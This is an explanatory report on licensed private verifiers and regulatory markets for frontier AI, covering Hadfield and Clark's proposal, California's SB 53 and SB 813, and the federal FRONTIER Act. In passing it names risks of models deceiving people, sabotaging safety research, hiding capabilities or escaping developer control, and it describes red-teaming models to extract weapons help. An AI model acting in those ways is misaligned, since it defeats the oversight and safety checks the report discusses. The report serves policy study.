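# Licensed private verifiers and regulatory markets for frontier AI companies

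## What a licensed private verifier is and why it has been proposed

A licensed private verifier is a company or nonprofit that a government permits to check whether the developers of the most capable AI models meet safety goals. The government decides what counts as safe enough, and the verifier does the technical work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed the arrangement for AI in December 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". Since 2025, legislators in California and the US Congress have drafted bills based on it. The 2025 versions of California's SB 813 used the term "multistakeholder regulatory organization" (MRO) for a verifier. Later versions, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the federal bill use "independent verification organization" (IVO).

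### Frontier developers and the rules they write for themselves

The companies in question are few. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among them. California's SB 53, a transparency law that took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties.

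The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the computing threshold and sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over three years. Only "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed verifier. Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, instead defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best, because capability tracks risk more closely than computing power does.

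A frontier AI framework is a document that sets out how a frontier AI company will find and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A framework typically sets a threshold of dangerous capability and describes the safeguards the company will apply once a model crosses it.

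Companies began to publish these documents voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and METR counted twelve that had done so. SB 53 then made it a legal requirement for large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but largely lets each company decide how strict to be on each one.

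*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may only mean that AI risk management is young. But many of the commitments are so vague that an outsider can't tell whether the company has kept them, which is harder to excuse. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54%, so a good part of the shortfall comes from companies' choices.

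A dispute over this kind of wording broke out within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for extended periods. In OpenAI's tests, the model did not have this ability.

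This defense rests entirely on OpenAI's own judgment. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, decided what it meant, chose the tests and read the results, and it conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It cited the opinion of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override that group. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove this power. None of this proves a violation. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity, while the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A fine can only come after a model ships, and Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before then.

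An earlier case was less ambiguous. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported from company documents that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterward, before SB 53 became law, violated it by releasing the model Grok Code Fast 1.

### Four jobs that "oversight" covers

Proposals for outside checking are easy to misread because "oversight" can mean any of four jobs. The first is setting the goal, the result that society wants, which lawyers call an outcome standard. The second is writing the technical standard, which turns the goal into particular tests with pass marks. The third is checking a given company against that standard. The fourth is licensing the checker, which a government may do when the checker is a private body, by deciding who is fit to check.

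The goal of a pre-release test for whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon can be stated in a phrase. In California's SB 53, the danger is "expert-level assistance" with such a weapon, while in the federal FRONTIER Act it is assistance that isn't publicly available. These goals differ slightly, since a model that gave modest help that nobody could find elsewhere would fit the federal phrase but perhaps not the Californian one.

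To turn either phrase into a test, somebody must choose the laboratory tasks, decide whether to switch off the model's refusals first, decide whether to compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, and set the result that would block the model's release. Two competent testers with the same goal could make these choices differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model, so whoever writes the technical standard holds a good deal of power. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* summarizes a related point from OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, that how well a model performs depends on the tools, memory and budget the evaluator gives it. (Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the IVO design and drafted model legislation for it.)

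Here is who would do each job for the biological-weapons test under four different regimes, in their simplest forms.

| Regime | Sets the goal | Writes the test | Runs the test and judges the result | Decides who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | Legislature | Government agency | Government agency | Legislature, by giving the agency the job |
| Self-regulation | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
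| Ordinary hired audit | Developer, in its own framework | Developer and auditor, by contract | Auditor | Developer, by choosing whom to hire |
| Licensed verifier | Legislature or agency | Verifier, with government approval | Verifier | Government, by granting or revoking a license |

Real arrangements mix these approaches. Governments already do some testing without having written a detailed rulebook. Brundage and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. SB 53 falls between direct regulation and self-regulation. It resembles what *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) calls management-based regulation, in which a firm assesses its own risks, writes its own plan and faces a penalty for departing from it. For the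 biological-weapons test, this means California defines the catastrophe and can penalize a developer for departing from its plan, but the developer still writes the test and grades the results.

When a developer hires an outside auditor, the audit happens on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to confidential information through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An auditor might be allowed to test the model only with its safeguards switched on, or might have no right to publish an alarming finding.

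Under licensing, the client would no longer set the auditor's goal, and a verifier that did poor work could lose its permission to operate. Verifiers could also have a broader task. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework even if the framework is weak. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, stresses that the act's verifiers would judge whether a framework, properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. Under the current bills, developers would typically still select and pay the bodies that certify them, which is the central objection in the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

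None of the four jobs includes the power to stop a release. If a verifier reported that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, somebody else would have to act on the report. Fathom's comparison shows little agreement about who that should be. The federal draft of June 2026 would have let attorneys general ask a court for an order, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter a deployment, and OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

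Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and "evaluation" for measuring or analyzing the properties of a model or of the company that runs it. "Assessment" covers both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organization to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Certification is the formal statement that the company or model has passed.

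These proposals would require verifiers to hold a license to do their work, but would not license developers or models. Designation is weaker because the government recognizes a verifier as qualified but still allows others to do similar work without that recognition. SB 813, as signed by the governor, offers only designation.

### The rationale

Supporters argue that government agencies lack the expertise and speed to write good safety rules for a technology that changes by the month, while companies have the expertise but are not accountable to anyone for how they use it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call these problems the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. Their earlier paper described the technical deficit partly in terms of money. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent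 $16.5 billion on research and development. On the democratic deficit, they conceded that self-regulation often responds to political pressure, since firms adopt it to avoid something stricter, but said that no accountable body formally oversees it. Licensed verifiers are meant to address both deficits. Private investment and competition would produce better tests, and elected governments would keep control of the goal. Fathom describes this as separating the builder, tester and standard-setter into three entities.

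The argument about companies is better supported than the argument about agencies. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a fair illustration of it, and developers have begun to concede the point. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 policy framework, as quoted by Fathom, that "self-assessment is not enough". On agencies, the National Science Foundation's budget is weak evidence about what a well-funded regulator could do, because the foundation funds research and does not regulate. British and American government testers have also already caught problems that developers had missed or left in place. A reader could accept that companies need outside checking and conclude that the state should simply hire more testers.

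Fathom's three-way separation also applies only to setting the goal. Once the goal is set, the same verifier writes the test and applies it. A license doesn't make testing any easier, because private experts face the same difficulty in designing evaluations as civil servants do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers, but warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

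The first paper lists OpenAI as an affiliation for both Clark and Hadfield, alongside Hadfield's university posts. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* identifies Clark as a co-founder of Anthropic. Both therefore had ties to the industry that their proposal would regulate, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

### From preprint to statute

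- **December 11, 2019.** Clark and Hadfield release *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* as a preprint.
- **February 21, 2025.** SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, begins its passage through the California legislature, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *SB 813*.
- **June 4, 2026.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It includes licensed verifiers for frontier models and, as the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates, a temporary override of state law.
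- **July 23, 2026.** Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House refers it to two committees the same day, as the history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records.
- **September 9, 2026.** Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

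## Regulatory markets: Hadfield and Clark's design

Hadfield first proposed a market in regulation in *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), a book about how law could keep up with a global economy. She and Clark applied the idea to AI in their 2019 preprint and published the fullest version in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in winter 2026. They call a licensed verifier a "private regulator". In their design, it checks a company's work, writes the technical rules that the company must follow, and can fine the company for breaking them.

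### Why they want a market

Hadfield and Clark begin with the technical deficit, which they illustrate by comparing AI with toys. In Canada, a soft toy fails its safety test if its outer fabric, held at a 45-degree angle, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A toymaker can run this test and find out whether its toy passes. AI law has few rules like it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Governments have hoped that private standards bodies would supply the detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) responded with a standard under which a business chooses its own objectives, such as fairness, and documents how it pursues them.

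Other scholars see the same gap. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) found little consensus even on which harms regulation should address, and identified no clear path to technical agreement on standards and metrics.

China is a partial counterexample, and Hadfield and Clark describe it fairly. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires generative AI developers to test their models on banks of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. So a government can get precise tests written within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody knows how these tests affect the quality and cost of AI systems. That is fair, but it shifts the difficulty from writing precise tests, which is feasible, to knowing whether a model that passes them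 is safe.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, traces the deficit to secrecy. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but an outsider who sends questions to a chatbot can't tell how much of the model's behavior comes from filters added afterward, or whether the company has changed the model since the test. This is a good argument for access to the companies' systems but a weaker one for private regulators, since a legislature could order companies to open their systems to a public agency. Hadfield proposes in the same article that developers disclose the size, training data and known risks of their frontier models to a confidential government registry. The 2019 preprint gives a reason to prefer private regulators. Clark and Hadfield thought companies would share data more freely under a commercial contract than with a government that might misuse it.

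The second premise is that standards bodies have a democratic deficit. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. ISO also sells its standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen on AI, under a license that forbids sharing them. But they don't think more open procedures would solve the problem, because they object to private bodies deciding these questions at all. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for the steam boilers that had been exploding on riverboats. That didn't require a democratic decision, because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. ISO's 2021 report on bias in AI, by contrast, offers engineers statistical measures of discrimination, a subject on which courts and legislatures have built up a large and contested body of law.

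By this test, catastrophic risk looks more like an exploding boiler than like bias, because nobody wants a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. People do disagree about how small the risk has to be, and about how much legitimate biology a model should refuse to discuss to keep it small. Hadfield sees a democratic deficit here because private companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. The democratic premise therefore supports having a government set the acceptable level of risk for frontier models, but it is less relevant to who should design the tests.

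That choice depends on a third premise, that only a market will draw enough money and talent into what Hadfield and Clark call regulatory technology. They mean tools and methods for monitoring and controlling what companies do, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. One example is software that automatically searches for strings of text that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. AI companies already build such tools, but for their own purposes. If the law required companies to buy regulation from outsiders, investors would have a reason to fund the outsiders. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to become a start-up of this kind.

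Hadfield and Clark's best evidence comes from finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments demanded far more reporting from banks, and private vendors responded with automated compliance tools, so legal requirements can evidently create an industry. But those vendors mostly automated rules that governments had already written, whereas private regulators of AI would have to work out what the rules should be. Hadfield and Clark mostly assert the other half of their premise, that the public sector can't do this work: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." British and American government testers have already found problems in unreleased models, which is evidence against that claim.

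Investment in evaluation has also begun without a federal licensing law. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access, and that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. But the developers still set the terms, and disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun. A licensing law may be needed more to change whom the evaluators answer to than to attract investment.

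### What a company would have to buy

The participants in a regulatory market are governments, private regulators and the companies they regulate, which Hadfield and Clark call targets. Governments set the outcomes that regulators must achieve, which may be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Governments then license several private regulators, either businesses or nonprofits, that can show their methods achieve these outcomes. The law requires each target to sign a contract with a licensed regulator, but the target can choose which one and can switch to another.

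The private regulator gets its power partly from this contract and partly from the government, which authorizes it to impose requirements and collect fines. It could write rules and inspect for compliance, as a public agency does, or go further. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might demand the data the cars produce, use machine learning to spot behavior that makes accidents more likely, and even modify the cars' algorithms.

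Hadfield says explicitly that the government's outcomes would be criteria for licensing the regulator and would not bind the target directly. A target in good standing with its regulator would be in good standing with the government. If a developer followed every instruction from its private regulator and its model still proved dangerous, the developer would have complied, but the regulator would have failed to meet the government's outcome and could lose its license. The design leaves largely open what the developer would owe to anyone the model harmed.

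Hadfield compares this with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine, suspend or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. FINRA is evidence that a private body can hold serious regulatory power under public supervision, but not that competition between such bodies works, because brokers have no rival to switch to. Hadfield acknowledges this and adds that the commission doesn't judge FINRA by outcomes either.

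*Liability for Misuse of Models* makes the same complaint about FINRA and cites a better example from Dean Ball, who has proposed a related scheme called "private governance". To list its shares on the London Stock Exchange's Alternative Investment Market, a company must hire a "nominated adviser". These advisers compete for clients, confirm that each client meets the market's admission rules, monitor it afterward and report breaches to the exchange. This is closer to a regulatory market than FINRA is, though an adviser who applies admission rules has a narrower job than a private regulator who must invent the tests.

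### What it adds to older methods

Hadfield and Clark place their proposal among several older alternatives to detailed government rules. Under performance-based regulation, a government sets a result and lets each company decide how to reach it. For example, a carmaker would have to keep accidents below a certain rate. Under management-based regulation, also called enforced self-regulation, the carmaker would write its own safety plan, perhaps with approval from the government or a certifier, and would have to follow it. SB 53 resembles this second approach.

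Either way, the company turns a public goal into technical rules for itself, and it has an obvious interest in making them lenient. In a regulatory market, a separate firm turns the goal into rules. The government still judges results, as in performance-based regulation, but it judges the results of the firm that wrote the rules.

The design also builds on regulatory intermediary theory, developed by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal. In its basic form, a regulator acts on an intermediary, which acts on the target. An intermediary can be anyone who works with a regulator to change the target's behavior, such as an auditing company or a charity that sets fair-trade standards. Governments usually turn to intermediaries because these already have skills or access that the government lacks, but Hadfield and Clark want to create skills that nobody has yet. This is why they insist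 on several firms competing for profit, whereas an ordinary certification scheme could manage with one competent nonprofit.

### Competing on price but not on quality

If companies can choose their regulator, they might choose the most lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators do not compete "on the quality of their regulatory services", by which they mean how well a regulator achieves the public's goals. A regulator must achieve the outcomes set by the government to get and keep a license, so every licensed regulator should be good enough, and companies can only shop for lower cost and greater efficiency. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to please their customers, but replies that a regulator's market share drops to zero if the government finds that it has failed.

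The design depends on the threat of losing a license to deter private regulators from being lenient, and that threat works only if the government is likely enough to catch them. Suppose a regulator could earn extra profit *G* by being lenient, its license is worth *L* in future profit, and the government would detect the leniency with probability *p*. Ignoring other penalties, the threat deters the regulator only if *pL* is greater than *G*. If the license is worth $100 million and leniency would attract a client worth $10 million, the government needs a greater than 10% chance of detecting it. This is easy enough when failures are common and visible. For example, a government can count the crashes of self-driving cars and compare the clients of one regulator with those of another. Engineered pandemics are too rare for such a comparison. Several years without one would be almost no evidence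 that a regulator's tests were good, because there would probably have been none under a careless regulator either.

The outcomes the government sets must also cover every important risk. If they covered biological weapons but not cyberattacks, a regulator might well attract companies by being lenient about cyberattacks. And the government must be willing to revoke a regulator's license. Hadfield and Clark want several regulators in each field partly because a government would hesitate to close the only one.

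Even if all of this holds, the claim is hard to reconcile with Hadfield and Clark's argument that market competition would spur regulators to develop more effective methods. If companies never pay extra for quality, a regulator gains nothing from a better test unless the test is also cheaper. Regulators would then invest in meeting the government's minimum at the lowest cost. Safety would improve further only when the government raised the minimum, and to do that it would have to know that something better was possible.

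### Licensing testers for biological weapons

Their example for frontier models partly solves this problem. It involves red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The government would first announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and the date by which every frontier developer, including those that release their models openly, must have a contract with one. The first licensing criterion would be a principle, because nobody yet knows what number to set. Hadfield and Clark suggest requiring an applicant's tests to justify "high confidence" that a model is "not vulnerable" to non-state actors using "state-of-the-art" methods to get its help in producing agents on a US government list of bioterrorism threats.

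An expert group at the licensing agency would decide what counts as "high confidence", "not vulnerable" and "state-of-the-art". It would give early guidance to companies planning to apply, rule on the first applications, and then re-examine the licensed companies' methods and results, probably often at first. Over time it would add more detailed requirements or numerical measures. Hadfield and Clark expect applicants to come from organizations that already do such work, including METR and Apollo Research. These groups could raise more philanthropic money to compete for contracts, or become businesses and seek investors.

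Requiring "state-of-the-art" methods raises the minimum standard automatically as testing improves. When one red team discovers a better way to extract dangerous help from a model, its rivals' methods are no longer state-of-the-art, and they must catch up or risk losing their licenses. The team that made the discovery also has a reason to tell the expert group, because doing so would raise its rivals' costs. This would reward better testing, which competition on price alone would not.

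The expert group, however, would have no rate of attacks to measure. It would have to judge the quality of the red teams' methods, so it would need to understand those methods about as well as the red teams do. Some of the technical deficit therefore returns, but less of it, because a government can more easily recruit one strong expert group than staff an agency to test every model. The group may also be able to measure performance directly. For drones, Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments stress-test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into the systems it protects. Similarly, the expert group could plant a weakness in a model, give the model to each red team, and see which teams find it. This would be much more likely to catch a careless tester than waiting for a disaster, but it would still miss kinds of weakness that the experts hadn't thought of.

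The experts would also need a clear goal, but Hadfield and Clark's wording varies, as the Californian and federal phrases do. Hadfield and Clark describe the objective as confidence that frontier models do not "significantly" increase the threat, while Hadfield gives as a possible outcome that a model doesn't increase the risk at all above what existing non-AI tools allow. The design reserves the choice between such goals for elected governments, but if a legislature required only "high confidence" and left the rest to the expert group, a few officials would make that choice.

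### Seven regulators in three countries

Hadfield and Clark also want regulatory markets to operate across borders. They note that countries have trouble agreeing on common rules, citing an effort to harmonize medical device regulation that began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years. In a regulatory market, countries wouldn't need to agree. Each would set its own target outcomes and license whichever private regulators it trusted, and a company could use a single regulator for several countries.

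Hadfield and Clark illustrate the design with facial recognition, where the aim is systems that work similarly well for different demographic groups. Seven hypothetical regulators use three methods, and three countries license different sets of these regulators.

| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Audit the training data to see whether it represents the population | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
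| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on samples of the system's output in use | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask panels of people, similar to juries, whether test cases show fair treatment | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that chooses Regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan and needs to satisfy only that regulator's checks on training data. A company that chooses Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries but might have to meet different statistical targets in each. A company that prefers the jury method can hire Regulator 7 and not sell in Japan, or also hire Regulator 6 if the Japanese market is worth the cost. Each country keeps control of its own goals, and companies deal with fewer regulators.

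The example shows how licenses could replace treaties, but it also undercuts the claim that licenses hold quality constant. The UAE refuses Regulators 1 to 3 because it doubts that checking training data is enough, and Japan refuses Regulator 7 because it doubts the judgment of panels. Both governments are judging methods. If they could measure how fairly each regulator's clients treated people, they could license on those results instead. Canada accepts all three methods, which test different things. A system trained on a balanced set of photographs can still make more mistakes with one group than another, so it might satisfy Regulator 1 and fail with Regulator 4. A Canadian company would be choosing between standards as well as prices.

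In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark note that a poorer country could save money by relying on the checks that richer countries make on the same regulators. They don't repeat the warning from their 2019 preprint that if governments in general relied on one another, all of them might invest too little in oversight.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about an AI system shouldn't automatically carry over to another jurisdiction, group of users or use, because the system's risks can change with its setting. A facial recognition system, for example, may perform evenly across Canada's population but not across Japan's. Country-specific targets would help, but each additional set of tests would reduce the savings expected from cross-border licensing. The warning matters less for biological weapons, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen is about equally dangerous wherever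 the user lives. One regulator's tests could therefore more reasonably serve many countries.

### Too few companies and too little oversight

Hadfield and Clark concede that their design wouldn't work everywhere, and frontier AI fits one of their conditions poorly. They say that if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, the field will struggle to support competing regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must fear losing some of them. Their favorable case has perhaps five or ten regulators overseeing 1,000 companies. Few companies build frontier models. If three regulators shared four clients and each had at least one, two of the regulators would have a single client. Losing that client would end their frontier business, so they would have a strong reason not to upset it. Hadfield and Clark hope that a global market would provide more scale, and regulators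 could also take work in other fields, such as banking or hiring, but neither would increase the number of leading AI developers.

The cost of entry could also limit the number of private regulators. Leicht argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that, under Ball's scheme, a regulator might have to meet expensive, government-assessed security standards before it could examine the leading developers' systems. This would make it much harder for new regulators to enter, give existing ones more power, and in effect let the government choose which private regulators could exist. The same problem would arise in Hadfield and Clark's design, since a red team with deep access to a frontier model would be an attractive target for spies.

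Even a large market could fail if one regulator came to dominate it, switching were too expensive, or the regulators colluded. Hadfield and Clark would guard against this with competition law, limits on market share, and rules that make switching easier. They also concede that regulators might work with their clients to cheat on the government's goals, and later critics have made this their main objection. Hadfield and Clark expect rival regulators to expose some of the cheating, because each would benefit if a competitor were discredited. That seems plausible where results are public, but a rival would have little way of knowing what a red team had left out of a confidential test.

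The model therefore depends on government oversight. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings of what happens when public oversight of private checkers is missing or underfunded. They accept that governments would still need more money and more technical staff, and that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will to regulate the technology industry". They also foresee that legislators might start to dictate the details themselves after a highly publicized accident, and that companies expecting this might not bother to cooperate with private regulators.

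Hadfield thinks governments would find private regulators easier to oversee than AI companies. There would be fewer of them, their licenses would require them to hand over whatever data the government demanded, and officials could judge their results without knowing the best method. For frontier AI, it is doubtful that there would be fewer regulators than companies, and officials mostly couldn't judge results, because the ones that matter most are disasters that haven't happened. Governments could demand data from private regulators, but a legislature could give an agency the same power over developers. Hadfield also thinks private regulators are probably no more prone to capture than public ones, and perhaps less, because politics doesn't control their budgets. She argues this from incentives and gives no data comparing the two.

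In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield formerly directed, brought together 33 experts to work out what a regulatory market would require in practice. They found the same dependence on government, concluding that governments needed clearer goals for safe AI, stronger technical expertise and faster procedures. They also concluded that licensing and insurance arrangements still had to be developed, and they recommended pilot projects.

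In a published reply, the Institute for Law and AI proposes replacing licensed verifiers with mandatory liability insurance for developers, so that the insurers assessing the risk would lose money if they underestimated it. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers can't price the risk until governments have made clear who is liable for what, so insurance depends on public action too. That is true, but it's no reason to prefer verifiers, which depend on public action at least as much.

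Hadfield and Freedman present IVOs as a way to put regulatory markets into practice, but they describe a different source of demand. In the *Jurimetrics* design, a company must buy regulation because the law penalizes it for going without. In their essay, a developer might instead seek verification because it would help in a lawsuit, lower its insurance premiums or qualify it for government contracts. A legislature can pass such a scheme more easily than a mandate, but a developer that dislikes every licensed verifier could decline to hire any, an option the original design removed.

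## California's SB 813: from liability shield to voluntary designation

In March 2025, a voluntary version of the idea reached the California legislature as SB 813, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom. The next month, policy researcher Dean Ball published a closely related proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under Ball's proposal, government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Applying would be optional, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The two proposals aren't independent, since Ball's acknowledgments list Fathom as one of three institutional homes and thank three people there, including Andrew Freedman.

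Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an essay written while Congress was debating a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, describes much the same system. A state or federal government would set goals for safety and risk, and IVOs would write the technical criteria and certify companies that asked. Fathom treats legal protection as optional. A certificate would also work as a seal of approval, like the mark that Underwriters Laboratories puts on smoke alarms. States could recognize one another's certificates as they do driver's licenses.

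Hadfield and Clark would penalize a company for operating without a private regulator. Ball's and Fathom's designs are voluntary, so a verifier has power over a company only while the company thinks the certificate is worth its cost. The reward for certification therefore limits how strict a verifier can be. Suppose a developer's only benefit from certification would be saving $20 million in expected legal costs. It would not hire a verifier whose requirements cost $30 million to meet, even if those requirements were sensible. The first version of SB 813 offered a very large reward for certification.

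### Immunity for certified AI

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. On March 26, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text. In *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, his office presented the new bill as a "third-way" model of oversight.

Under the March text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), the state attorney general would designate one or more MROs for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have to submit a plan explaining how it would audit AI models and applications, how it would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control, and which model updates would require a new certificate. The attorney general could reject a plan but not change it. The MRO would then certify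 that developers had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. The bill covered all kinds of AI, from frontier models to simple applications.

In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, certification at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. The only exception was intentional misconduct. This went well beyond Ball's proposal, which concerns misuse by customers. For example, SB 813 would have blocked a claim from a patient injured by a certified medical system's own error while a doctor was using it properly, but Ball's safe harbor would not.

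The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and still puts the cars on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the software's developer, because the defense protected anyone a plaintiff might sue over the certified product. The analysis added that such a company would have a reason not to investigate problems, since its findings might later make its conduct look intentional.

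This criticism is hard to answer. The defense depended on the certificate alone, so almost nothing a company did after certification would have affected its liability. An MRO was supposed to withdraw certificates from unsafe products, but the bill gave the attorney general few ways to find out if it didn't. Each MRO would audit its own independence from the AI industry and report the result. The only penalty an MRO faced was loss of its designation.

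Fathom also had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee's staff that probably only a handful of organizations could qualify as MROs and that it was one of them. A coalition of three advocacy groups pointed out that the bill required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO, apparently even if no applicant was good enough.

Opposition came from both consumer advocates and business. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs in such lawsuits, argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. They said careful companies could therefore cite good MRO standards in court without a new defense, and injured people shouldn't lose their claims because of poor ones. The three-group coalition wanted the shield removed and said it would be better to require AI companies to submit to regulation.

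The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise, and that the bill left terms such as "significant harm" undefined and shut industry out of the MROs. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as ISO. Businesses stood to gain most from the shield, so their opposition suggests that they doubted it was worth a new set of private overseers. The supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, some of them AI academics. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautiously favored the bill as a possible alternative to heavy-handed regulation, but warned legislators not to let bodies meant to be voluntary acquire coercive power.

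### A weaker shield, then none

McNerney agreed to amendments, and the Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. The May 1 version replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care until the other side introduced evidence to the contrary. The presumption would protect only developers, so the fleet owner in the committee's example would have lost its protection. The amendments also clarified that MROs would certify particular models and applications rather than companies. The attorney general would have to set minimum requirements for MROs' plans and write rules on conflicts of interest, and could charge fees to cover the cost.

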